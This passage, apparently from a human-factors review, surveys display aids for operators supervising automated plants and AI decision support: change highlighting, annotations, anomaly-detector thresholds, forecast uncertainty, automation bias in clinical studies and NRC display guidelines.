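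*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested a simple form of highlighting. The simulator imitated a dynamic positioning system, which uses thrusters to hold a ship in place automatically. The screen showed nine numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the target position. When a number changed by more than a set amount within five seconds, an up or down arrow appeared beside it and stayed there even if the number steadied.

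The 22 students each completed 12 scenarios, half of them with arrows. In half of the scenarios, they worked on an unrelated task for about the last two minutes before an alarm. When the alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship, based on the number of limits passed and abnormal changes.

| Before the alarm | Correct responses without arrows | Correct responses with arrows |
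|---|---|---|
| Watching the display | 80% | 70% |
| Working on another task | 58% | 78% |

After an interruption, the arrows raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the students' individual gains. This effect is fairly large, but each student made only three decisions in each condition. For students who had watched throughout, the drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% was not significant. The arrows also cut the average response time after interruptions from 26.4 to 23.9 seconds, but this difference was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. Students who had watched throughout needed less than 15 seconds. Arrows can show what has changed, but returning operators still have to remember the task and work out what the changes mean.

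One of the experiment's example screens shows how a correct arrow can mislead, although the experiment did not compare correct arrows with wrong ones. The only arrow was beside the distance from the target position. Wave height and the ship's roll were both over their limits but had no arrows because they had not changed during the scenario. The right response was to detach the ship. A student who counted only the item with the arrow would have chosen "Monitor", the second-mildest response. An operator could make the same mistake whenever a display highlights changes but not values that are already dangerous.

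A designer can also make unimportant items less conspicuous. St. John and Smallman describe an air defence display that used simple rules to estimate each aircraft's threat and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Performance improved substantially. The faded symbols stayed on the screen, so operators could still find an aircraft whose threat the rules had underestimated.

### Annotations

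If a crew cleans the fouling tank's outlet and the valve closes from 75% to 50% within minutes, the change looks like a sudden disturbance on a trend graph. If the graph has a line at that time labelled "outlet cleaned", the next shift can see what happened and that readings from before the cleaning make a poor baseline. The control system can mark some events itself, such as changes of set point or switches from automatic to manual control, but a person has to record events that no sensor measures.

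Annotations can also interpret the data, which is harder to automate. In the hospital experiment by van der Meulen and colleagues, only the summaries written by clinicians led to better decisions than the trend graphs. The messages in Hornsby's engine display identified a deviation but did not explain it.

A note placed on the data can cover something the operator needs to see. St. John and Smallman compare two ways to show notes. A whiteboard-style display puts every note directly on the map, where people can read it immediately, but after a long interruption they may face overlapping notes in no clear order. A separate list keeps the map clear, but people have to select an entry to see where it belongs.

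In a simulated military mission, a compromise that showed new messages on the map and hid older ones until the user selected them worked better than either. St. John and Smallman suggest that this suits people returning from an interruption, whose main task is to catch up, while a separate list may suit people who monitor continuously alongside other tasks. For the tank, the trend graph could show notes from the last shift in full and older ones as small ticks. St. John and Smallman developed the displays they recommend, so independent tests would carry more weight.

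Smallman and Cook proposed an annotation that links a trend to its possible cause. Their prototype for supervising several military missions places relevant conditions, such as the weather, beside each mission's trend icons. If a communications mission is losing resilience and the weather is bad, the supervisor sees both in one row. They describe the design but report no test with users.

### CHEX and instant replay

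Smallman and St. John developed CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a tool for people who return to a display after an interruption. It detects significant changes and lists each one in a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description, such as a drop in altitude. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes in the table. The user can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change.

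Smallman and St. John's first experiment, in 2003, compared CHEX with a plain naval display, a fixed table not linked to the map, and the same table plus red circles around the changed aircraft. Participants monitored 13 or 40 aircraft and sometimes had to stop for a minute of mental arithmetic. Their 2005 summary doesn't give the number of participants. With the plain display, participants correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. The fixed table helped, but adding the circles didn't improve results further. All the circles looked the same, so they showed where something had changed but not what had changed or which change mattered most. St. John and Smallman report that finding critical changes took 29% longer with the circles than with CHEX.

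The second experiment, by St. John and colleagues, had 35 participants, seven for each of five displays:

- a plain map with details of the selected aircraft
- the same map with an instant replay button
- replay with red triangles marking the changed aircraft
- red triangles on the live map, with a sound for each change
- the CHEX table, also with a sound

Each participant watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes per scenario. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while participants rated their workload. To report a change, they had to select the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed.

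| Display | Changes reported | Average time to report a change seen live | Average time to report a change made during an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 60% | 17 s | 23 s |
| Instant replay | 60% | 22 s | 32 s |
| CHEX | 100% | 1 s | 10 s |

The times exclude the interruptions. St. John and colleagues put the overall saving with CHEX at 57% compared with the plain map. That is about right for changes made during an interruption, but too low if participants really reported live changes in one second. The one-second figure may be an error, because it seems very short for hearing a sound, finding the row and selecting the attribute. However, the times cover only changes that people reported correctly. People with the plain map probably missed many of the hardest changes, which would make their average time misleadingly short.

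The choice of display accounted for about 58% of the variation in response time, 80% in misses and 62% in wrong reports, as calculated from the published test statistics. These shares are probably a little too high because there were only seven people per display, but the differences between displays were far too large to be due to chance.

Triangles on the live map produced almost as few misses as CHEX, but more wrong reports than any other display. Participants could see which aircraft had changed, but often had to guess how. In this task, triangles that appeared only during a replay led to more misses than triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change.

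Replay takes time away from the live display. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption takes six seconds to replay. But each replay ran from the start of the last interruption up to the present, so the longer participants waited to start it, the longer it took. They used the basic replay about 32 times per scenario, although there were five interruptions. Even at six seconds each, those replays would have taken more than three of the scenario's 15 minutes. Participants used replay just as much in later scenarios, so they apparently did not notice that it was slowing them down.

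The experiment was also close to ideal for CHEX. The significant changes were specified in the simulation, so the table could list all of them and nothing else. Participants only had to report changes, and they could do that largely by working through the table, which makes a perfect detection rate less surprising.

### CHEX with other work to do

Vallières and colleagues tested a copy of CHEX on 51 students doing a busier task. Each student acted as a radar operator on a frigate, classified aircraft by five characteristics, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. Some aircraft turned hostile without warning, and students had to notice this to defend the ship. Only half the students had the CHEX table.

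The CHEX table did not help. Students with the table missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that was not significant. Hostile aircraft hit the ship more often when students had the table. The effect size (d) was 0.77 standard deviations, conventionally a medium to large effect. Students with the table also rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3.

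Eye tracking suggests why. Students spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the table, so most were probably too busy to use it properly. But compared with students without the table, they more often looked at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, and still failed to respond. The table seems to have added to the demands on their attention.

In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to detect critical changes. This time CHEX greatly reduced misses (d = 1.6), made detection faster (d = 0.66) and lowered mental load. Students looked at the table 11.5% of the time. Vallières and colleagues conclude that CHEX works when people have attention to spare but can otherwise do harm.

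That explanation fits both experiments, but the second did more than remove the other tasks. It also had the computer work out whether an aircraft was hostile, so students could check a table entry at a glance. In the first, they had to go through the aircraft's five characteristics. The copied table was also less selective than the original. It listed every change, though only eight of the 33 in each scenario were critical, and it made no sound and did not mark the critical ones. A table limited to critical changes might have helped even busy students, but these experiments did not test one. A plant operator who has to handle alarms, telephone calls and procedures at once is more like the students in the first experiment.

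### From a detector's score to a mark

A table like CHEX can use simple rules, such as "altitude below 10,000 feet". An anomaly detector instead calculates a score for how unusual a reading is. The score might be a residual divided by its standard deviation, the distance of a combination of readings from its normal pattern, or the output of a neural network. The system draws a mark if the score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, a designer can run the detector on data from normal operation and pick the value that only a small share of scores exceed, for example 0.1%.

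A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a plant gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If it checks 200 variables every minute, an eight-hour shift contains 200 × 480, or 96,000 checks. At 0.1%, that gives 96 false marks, or one every five minutes. Now suppose that one real fault occurs during the shift and the detector catches such faults 95% of the time:

share of marks that are true = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 96) ≈ 1%

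The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of normal readings, but with only one real fault a shift, about 99% of its marks are false. If each mark takes 30 seconds to check, the operator spends 48 minutes of the shift on false ones. If there were only one real fault a month, about one mark in 9,000 would be true.

The share of marks that are correct depends heavily on how often faults occur, which helps explain why detection aids can look better in experiments than in a plant. The second CHEX experiment had 36 significant changes every 15 minutes, or 1,152 in eight hours. If a detector caught 95% of them and also produced 96 false marks in that time, 92% of its marks would be correct. An operator could reasonably trust a mark in that simulation but would have good reason to doubt one from the same detector in a quiet plant, where real changes are rare.

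### Reducing false marks

A higher threshold gives fewer false marks but may delay or miss real ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that threshold, a fault that the detector catches 95% of the time shifts the reading by about 4.9 standard deviations. The table compares several remedies for such a fault.

| Rule for showing a mark | False marks per shift | Chance of marking the fault | Share of marks that are true |
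|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above 3.3 | 96 | 95% | 1% |
| Any score above 4.9 | 0.1 | 52% at the first check, 97% within five | 84% counting only the first check |
| Three scores in a row above 3.3 | 12 | At least 86% in the first three minutes | 7% |
| Two variables in one group above 3.3 at once | 0.4 | 90% if the fault shifts two variables | 68% |
| Graded marks, counting only dark ones for scores above 4 | 6 | 83% | 12% |

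The higher threshold looks best because the detector gets a new chance every minute to catch a lasting fault. But this calculation depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, and real readings often include more extreme values than the curve predicts. The false-mark rate at that threshold is also hard to check, because a designer would need about a million normal readings to see even one false mark.

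A persistence rule shows a mark only when the score stays high for several checks in a row. The table assumes that a false score has a 50% chance of continuing into the next minute. The 96 false scores then form about 48 episodes, of which a quarter last at least three minutes, leaving 12 false marks. If noise were independent from minute to minute, three false scores in a row would almost never occur. The rule also delays every true mark by two minutes. This hardly matters for a tank that fills over hours but could matter a great deal for a reactor that overheats in minutes.

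Grouping combines related variables. In the table, the 200 variables form 20 groups of ten, and the system shows a mark only when two variables in a group have high scores in the same minute. Independent noise rarely causes this, although a shared disturbance could. The rule would miss the fouling tank, because for three weeks only the valve opening moves. A milder form of grouping marks the tank whenever any of its variables has a high score, and lists the readings when the operator selects the tank. This lets the operator deal with ten marks from one fault as a single event, but it does not make the detector more accurate.

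Graded marks show how strong the evidence is instead of hiding everything below a threshold. A weak score might produce a faint outline and a strong one a dark triangle. A busy operator can attend only to the dark marks, and one with more time can also look at the faint ones. Tappan and colleagues applied this principle when they added growing triangles to patient monitors. A designer can also make a mark darken the longer the evidence lasts.

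### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Some AI systems that mark unusual readings also name the likely fault and recommend what to do. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested such a system with 47 people in a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Everyone could see written procedures on screen, and one group also had a box showing the AI's suggestions.

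A probabilistic model of the plant, built from expert knowledge, identified the fault before an alarm sounded and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. When a step required an exact setting, a second model, trained by trial and error in simulation, calculated it. As a safeguard, the system showed this value only if it fell within the reasonable range given by the probabilistic model. Otherwise it showed only the range. When the suggestion changed, the button for acknowledging it blinked.

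People with AI support reacted sooner, recovered from alarms faster, opened fewer screens and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. According to the results section, their situation awareness was also lower, but according to the abstract, the system increased it. The lower score is plausible, because people who follow short instructions have less need to look around the plant. Eye tracking showed that some participants concentrated on the suggestions, some ignored them in favour of the procedures, and others compared the two.

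In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 of the 92 participants in a larger experiment in the same simulator. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. The first of four groups had ordinary alarms, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI suggestions as well. The last two groups match those in the 2024 study and probably include many of the same people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

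Each participant faced three faults. In the two simpler ones, a failure threatened the pressure in a methanol tank. AI support significantly shortened reaction and recovery times and reduced the number of alarms. In the second of these faults, it also led to more accurate settings and less serious consequences.

The third fault, in the cooling equipment, set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes while a colleague made repairs in the plant. With AI support, they acknowledged significantly more alarms, but no other measure differed significantly, including the number of errors. Operators need help most in situations like this, but reading and applying suggestions may have been too much on top of the alarms, much as the CHEX table was for the busy radar operators.

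In that scenario, participants with a simpler aid, prioritised alarms, made fewer errors than those with ordinary alarms (p = 0.034) and controlled the reactor for longer before its temperature rose sharply (p = 0.002), though their settings were less accurate. The AI group also had prioritised alarms, which left less room for AI support to improve performance. Amazu and colleagues made almost 100 statistical comparisons, of which about five would be significant by chance alone. The result for errors could be one of these. The faster recoveries with AI support in the simpler scenarios are much less likely to be due to chance, because their p-values rounded to zero.

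The AI system warned early, named the fault and gave instructions, so neither study shows how much each part contributed. In the 2024 results, participants who found the suggestions easier to understand also had better situation awareness. This hints that explanations help, but a better grasp of the plant may instead have made the suggestions easier to follow. To test this, an experiment would have to show some operators only a mark beside the tank's valve and others the same mark with a reason, such as "valve 75% open, 50% expected at this inflow".

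Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. They propose adding a layer to their own system that would use the plant's readings, the alarms and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator was about to fail, and then offer to automate the recovery. They developed the prediction from recordings of the experiment, so the effect of such an offer on operators is still unknown.

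## When the baseline or the forecast is wrong

A residual of zero means only that a reading matches its expected value. If the expected value is wrong, the residual can be zero when an outlet is fouled or large when it is clean. Forecasts can also be wrong. Operators can sometimes catch these errors by checking the readings, but in several experiments people followed wrong predictions even with contradicting data in front of them.

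### How a reference goes wrong

The table shows four errors in the reference for the tank's outlet valve. In each case the true inflow is 10 m³ an hour, which requires the valve to be 50% open if the outlet is clean.

| Error | Opening the display expects | Actual opening | What the operator sees | True state of the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline month includes a week of fouling | 42–61% | 60% | Normal | Has lost a sixth of its capacity |
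| The plant switches to a thicker liquid | 50% | 67% | Residual of +17 points | Clean |
| The valve has worn and passes 10% more than when new | 50% | 50% | Residual of zero | Has lost 9% of its capacity |
| The inflow meter reads 12 m³/h instead of 10 | 60% | 60% | Residual of zero | Has lost a sixth of its capacity |

A month of clean running gives the valve a mean opening of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the fouling begins in the last week of a four-week baseline period, the calculation counts the drift as ordinary variation. The mean rises only to 51.2%, but the standard deviation rises to 3.2 points, so the upper limit of a band of three standard deviations moves from 56% to 61%. A designer can exclude periods with known faults or repairs, but can't exclude a fault that nobody has found yet. Comparing the new standard deviation with an earlier month's would at least raise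 suspicion.

The thicker liquid causes a false deviation. A clean outlet passes only 15 m³ an hour of it, so the display shows the same residual as it would if the outlet had lost a quarter of its capacity. Software can warn that conditions are outside the range of the model's data, but only if it measures the condition that changed. Here the software can't warn of the change, because the inflow is an ordinary 10 m³ an hour and the tank has no sensor for thickness.

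Wear changes the plant slowly. Before any fouling, the worn valve needed to open only 45.5%, a residual of −4.5 points. An engineer who saw the average residual drift in that direction over several months could recalculate the model. But if the outlet had already begun to foul, that much fouling would count as normal in the new model.

A failed sensor can hide a real fault or indicate one that doesn't exist. In Abbott's engine experiment, the false pressure reading made healthy engine readings look too low, while the inflow meter in the table makes a fouled outlet look clean. A failed input also led the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to run aground near Nantucket in 1995. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) associates the accident with inappropriate use of automation. The ship's satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and was estimating the position from speed and heading,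 without accounting for wind and current. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it grounded. A second navigation system was working, but the officers did not use it to check the first.

### A baseline that follows the fault

A baseline that updates automatically can follow a slow fault, and with a high update weight it can follow a fast one too. Suppose the system reads the tank's level once an hour and moves the baseline halfway to the new reading (a weight of 0.5). It then marks any level more than 5 points from the new baseline as unusual. The outlet fouls, and the level starts to climb at 4 points an hour.

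| Hours since the rise began | Level | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 64% | 62% | 2 |
| 2 | 68% | 65% | 3 |
| 3 | 72% | 68.5% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 76% | 72.3% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 76.1% | 3.9 |

The baseline lags behind the level, as a smoothed trend line does, and settles 4 points below it, so the level reaches its alarm limit without producing a mark.

If the system compared the level with the old baseline before updating that baseline, the difference would be 6 points after two hours and would settle at 8, so the mark would appear. But if the level rose at 2 points an hour, the difference would settle at only 4 points and the mark would still not appear.

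With a weight of 0.01, the baseline hardly moves, and the system marks the 4-point rise after two hours whichever step comes first. Slow faults remain a problem. During the three-week fouling, the valve opening takes about four days to move 5 points from a fixed reference of 50%, but about seven days to move 5 points from a slowly updated baseline. That is still two weeks before the level moves, so a designer might accept the delay.

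A fixed reference avoids the delay, but after the season changes or a part wears, readings deviate from it constantly until someone recalculates it. Operators will probably stop paying attention to a permanent deviation. Alternatively, the baseline can stop updating whenever a reading is outside its range. This keeps an obvious fault out of the baseline but would not have helped in the case shown in the table, where the difference never reached the threshold.

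A second check that compares the updated baseline with the original would have worked there. It alerts the operator if the updated baseline moves more than 5 points from the original 60%. In the table, this happens at three hours, two hours before the high-level alarm. A planned change of set point would also trigger the check, so a person has to confirm whether the new baseline is legitimate.

The check works only if the original baseline was sound. To find an error in the baseline, the operator needs data that was not used to calculate it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an untested worked example from air traffic control, in which controllers compare an AI system's predictions with flight strips (a written record for each flight) and alerts from ground staff. For the tank, the operator could use the flow meters in the same way, provided the suspect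 baseline was not calculated from them.

Operators may not notice that a baseline has drifted, even if they remember the old one. Wickens (1991), in *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems*, summarises two experiments on how people revise an estimate as evidence comes in. People who watched five changing values adjusted their estimates too much, while people deciding whether to continue a simulated military flight adjusted too little. Wickens had no firm explanation for the difference.

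### Aids that are sometimes wrong

Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, studied wrong predictions in a flight simulator. The traffic display predicted the paths of the pilot's own aircraft and of an intruder that the pilot had to avoid. In the first experiment, more predictive information improved performance and lowered pilots' workload ratings. Pilots did not seem to spend more time looking down at the busier display.

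In the second experiment, the predictions were occasionally wrong. This hurt performance somewhat, especially when the wrong prediction showed a complicated conflict, which suggests that pilots were relying on the predictor a lot. Still, they seemed to divide their attention between it and the raw data about as they should have. They knew how unreliable the predictor was, and few operators have such good information about their forecasts.

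Below some level of reliability, people would do better without an aid. A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon put that level at about 70% for diagnostic aids, which judge whether something is wrong. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put it at about 75% and suggest that people may keep depending on an aid below that level when they should ignore it.

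These thresholds are rough guides for designers. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who is right 50% of the time without it, but hurt someone who is right 90% of the time. As with anomaly marks, the value of an aid also depends on how common faults are.

People adapt to the quality of an aid. Schuler combined results from earlier experiments and found that people more often followed an aid without checking when it was more accurate, and more often looked at other information when it was less accurate. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people looked for threats in images with an imperfect aid while also doing a tracking task. They used feedback after each trial to adjust their behaviour.

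A plant operator seldom gets feedback that quickly, and acting on a forecast can prevent any feedback. If the display predicts a high level and the operator clears the outlet, the level never reaches the alarm limit, and nobody knows whether the forecast was right.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who check automation too little. This happens when other tasks compete for attention, as they do in a busy control room. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

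### Wrong AI predictions with the data in view

Showing raw data beside a forecast can help people catch an error in the forecast, but they often miss it anyway. In the experiment closest to monitoring work, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that each participant rated their concern about ten patients, scoring each from 0 to 10. The display always showed vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed an AI prediction of the need for emergency care, AI annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither.

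Participants performed well if they were more concerned about emergency patients than about the others. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, which probably means that participants became more concerned about the non-emergency patients than the emergency ones. The annotations made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. The researchers think that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed the annotations. A less conspicuous bar might have had less influence, but the experiment did not vary the bar's appearance.

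In a second experiment, the AI became less accurate as the task went on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% for the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

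The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians agreed with it 42% of the time. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly, so the recordings were not the main cause of the drop.

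Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Physicians lost confidence in their own judgement before they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because they initially believed it was 96% accurate.

The AI's accuracy declined much faster than most equipment ages, which should have made the decline easier to notice. But the physicians saw only 40 cases and did not learn the correct answers. In the last block, the sound and picture also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of malfunction, so the results there reflect this mismatch as well as the AI's accuracy.

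Experts resist wrong advice better than less experienced people do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists who thought they were testing a new AI product. The category it suggested was correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

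*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a less worrying picture overall than these results. It counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of professionals doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. But the radiologists were professionals doing a familiar task, so realistic work does not always prevent the bias.

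None of the three medical experiments had a comparison group that couldn't see the raw data, so we can't tell from them how much seeing the data helped. But their results show that designers can't rely on visible data to offset the effect of a wrong prediction.

### Drawing the uncertainty of a forecast

A single forecast line looks equally certain everywhere, so a designer can add a shaded band around it to show how the uncertainty changes. Suppose the tank is at 68% and rising at 4 percentage points an hour, with a standard error of 0.6 points an hour in that rate. If the present level is accurate, the standard error of the forecast is 0.6 points multiplied by the number of hours ahead.

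| Hours ahead | Forecast | Range with a 50% chance | Range with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 71.6–72.4% | 70.8–73.2% |
| 2 | 76% | 75.2–76.8% | 73.6–78.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 78.8–81.2% | 76.5–83.5% |

A band shows one of these ranges. A fan chart shows several at once, with the darkest shade in the middle. An operator could misread either one as a forecast that the level will swing more and more widely, when the level may rise smoothly and only be harder to predict further ahead.

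A third method is to run the model perhaps 20 times with slightly different assumptions and draw each result as a thin line. This works better than a band when the future could take two distinct courses. If the tank starts at 60%, the level will reach 72% in three hours if the outflow holds at 8 m³/h, but 81% if the outflow falls by another 1 m³/h each hour. The paths form two groups, and the operator can see that the level depends on whether the outlet is still fouling. A band would also shade the levels in between, where few paths go.

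All three drawings can give false reassurance, because they show only the uncertainty the designer put into the calculation. The 95% band in the table allows for error in the rate but assumes the rate stays constant. For the tank that starts at 60% and keeps fouling, the same calculation gives a three-hour range of 68.5 to 75.5%, but the true level will be 81%.

There is little evidence on how well operators read drawings of forecast uncertainty while monitoring. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a related planning task, in which a prototype showed forecasts of care demand and staff absences with their uncertainty. Although an information button explained how to read the drawing, participants scored lowest on the questions that asked which days were most and least uncertain. An operator who only glances at a forecast between other tasks might do worse.

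Like the bioreactor screen, the prototype had a view that compared past forecasts with what happened. A plant can use this comparison to check its bands. About 19 out of 20 readings should fall inside a 95% band. If only 12 do, the band is too narrow and the display makes the forecasts look more precise than they are.

### Reducing over-reliance

Showing an AI system's confidence helped in one experiment on high-stakes decisions, though not in monitoring work. According to *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence became significantly better at following its correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones. Showing them its detailed reasoning did not immediately change how much they relied on it, and charts of its performance made no significant difference. In Schuler's research, people who knew how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster than those who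 had to find out for themselves.

But confidence figures have the same weakness as forecast bands. If a model was built without data on the thicker liquid, its confidence figures may be just as high for that liquid as for the usual one. Designers should therefore calculate confidence partly from recent errors, not only from the model's own estimate.

Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit in asking physicians to make up their own minds before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, those who classified the sound first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Many of the physicians who classified first apparently gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The result does not rule out the method for other kinds of work.

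A general warning about AI error may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that people who received one adopted less of an AI system's bias. But a warning strong enough to make operators distrust every forecast could lead them to reject correct ones. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with little trust in an AI assistant were more likely to reject its correct advice, while people with the most trust were the most likely to follow its wrong advice. With a more specific warning, such as "not tested with this liquid", an operator knows when to be careful.

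Designers can also make it easier for operators to disagree with a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. For the tank, this is a reason to put the flow meters and valve opening beside the forecast instead of two screens away, and to let the operator reject a forecast without filling in a form.

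Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and AI developers should share the job of finding malfunctions, since they can track many cases at once. Counting errors could have exposed the failing AI in their experiment. In the second block alone, it made four errors in ten cases. If it had been 96% accurate, the chance of four or more would have been about 1 in 2,300. A hospital may have to wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis before it can count an error, whereas a plant often gets the actual reading within hours.

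## Standards, law and the supervision of autonomous and AI systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes detailed guidelines on trend graphs, normal ranges, forecasts and deviation bars for nuclear control rooms. European law on AI is much less specific. It requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to detect unexpected behaviour, but companies can choose the displays.

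### Display guidelines for nuclear plants

NRC staff use NUREG-0700 to review the screens, panels and alarms of nuclear plants. The current version, Revision 4, is O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues' *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2026). Its section on information displays has only minor changes. The table lists recommendations from Revision 3, NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which gives the source of each one. The sources include a 1994 collection of guidelines, the NRC's 1996 general plan for reviewing safety reports, and a 2000 technical report on advanced displays.

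| Subject | Recommendation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Normal values | Show them on the display, for example as a line | 1994 guidelines |
| Trend graphs | Offer time windows of different lengths | 1994 guidelines |
| Several curves | Combine them in one graph, but only if operators need to compare them | 1994 guidelines |
| Forecasts | Draw them differently from actual data, for example as dashed lines | 1994 guidelines |
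| Rate of change | Keep minor fluctuations out of it, and warn when it does not represent the trend | 1996 review plan |
| Deviation bars | Put zero in the centre and give the normal range at most 10% of the scale | 1996 review plan |
| Future states | Help operators project them when safety requires it | 2000 technical report |
| Calculated values | Let operators see how the computer produced them | 2000 technical report |

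These recommendations are not binding, and a reviewer can accept a design that departs from them. But a US regulation requires a safety display that can show "data trends on demand" and indicate when the plant is approaching or exceeding a limit. The NRC introduced such displays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when plants had no effective way to monitor their main safety functions.

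The rule for deviation bars makes large deviations obvious but leaves little room to show small ones. Suppose a bar for the tank's level is 200 pixels tall and covers 20 percentage points on either side of the normal 60%. The normal range of 58.5% to 61.5% takes up 15 pixels, or 7.5% of the bar. A drift from the middle of that range to its edge would move the bar only 7 or 8 pixels. In E-MACS, the green zone took up a third of each column, and Summers wanted it even larger. Neither the NRC's limit nor Summers's proposal comes with an experiment comparing scales.

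The NRC also recommends that the computer check safety data continuously and label each value as valid, invalid or unvalidated. It can compare duplicate sensors, or compare a reading with a value calculated from other measurements. The second comparison produces a residual, used here to find bad sensors instead of process faults. If the tank's level is 8 points below the level calculated from its flow balance, the software might label the reading "invalid", although a leak would produce the same disagreement. An operator who trusted the label might replace the gauge and miss the leak. The NRC recommends keeping the individual sensor readings available, which gives the operator a chance to notice the mistake.

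Another guideline suggests adding text to a graphic when something needs attention, and gives the example "Possible Pressure Valve Failure". Software would need more evidence than a residual to justify naming a cause like that.

The NRC's guidelines also let operators set temporary alarms, for instance to follow a faulty pump or a variable approaching a limit. These alarms must look different from the built-in ones, which lets a colleague who takes over the desk tell which alarms the previous operator added. They must not override the built-in alarms, and the plant must control who adds or removes them. This is a sensible compromise between the improvised alarms that researchers saw in nuclear control rooms and the standard screens that Nixon and colleagues prefer.

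### How much of the guidance rests on experiments

The sources in the table are mostly earlier guidelines, so they do not show directly which recommendations experiments support. NRC's 2000 technical report, *Advanced Information Systems Design*, describes how the researchers developed its guidelines. They first looked for existing standards and handbooks, then turned to published research, industry experience and a study of their own. Some of the guidelines rest on experiments, some on agreement between existing standards, and some on the researchers' judgement of good practice. Outside specialists then reviewed them.

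The researchers found little about advanced displays in the standards but a great deal in the research literature. Most of the experiments used simple systems, simple tasks and inexperienced participants, so the researchers were wary of applying the results to nuclear plants. They also found weaknesses in the methods of the experiments on ecological displays. Some results contradicted existing guidance. For example, people performed better with very dense displays, and operators preferred them.

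The guideline on future states comes from this report. The NRC bases it on the theory that understanding a situation includes projecting what will happen next. That is a good reason to help operators look ahead, but it does not show that they will do better with a forecast than with a trend graph. Pilots did slightly worse with Trujillo's predictive dial than with a plain one.

The recommendation to show normal values has better support, although much of the evidence came later. In the 2010 refinery experiment, operators noticed more changes with gauges that showed normal ranges, though the layout may have helped too. Drawing forecasts as dashed lines is mostly common sense. It takes almost no effort and prevents an obvious confusion, so the lack of a dedicated experiment matters less.

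Process plants have their own standard, ISA-101, which the International Society of Automation first published in 2015. It mainly covers how a company develops and maintains its control screens, including writing a design philosophy and a style guide, and leaves many graphical details to the company.

### A trend board for several missions

People have supervised automated plants for decades, but in 2013 the US military still needed two or more people to operate one drone on one mission. It wanted one person to supervise several missions at once. Smallman and Cook adapted their trend icons for this purpose in a prototype called the Contextualized Trend Board.

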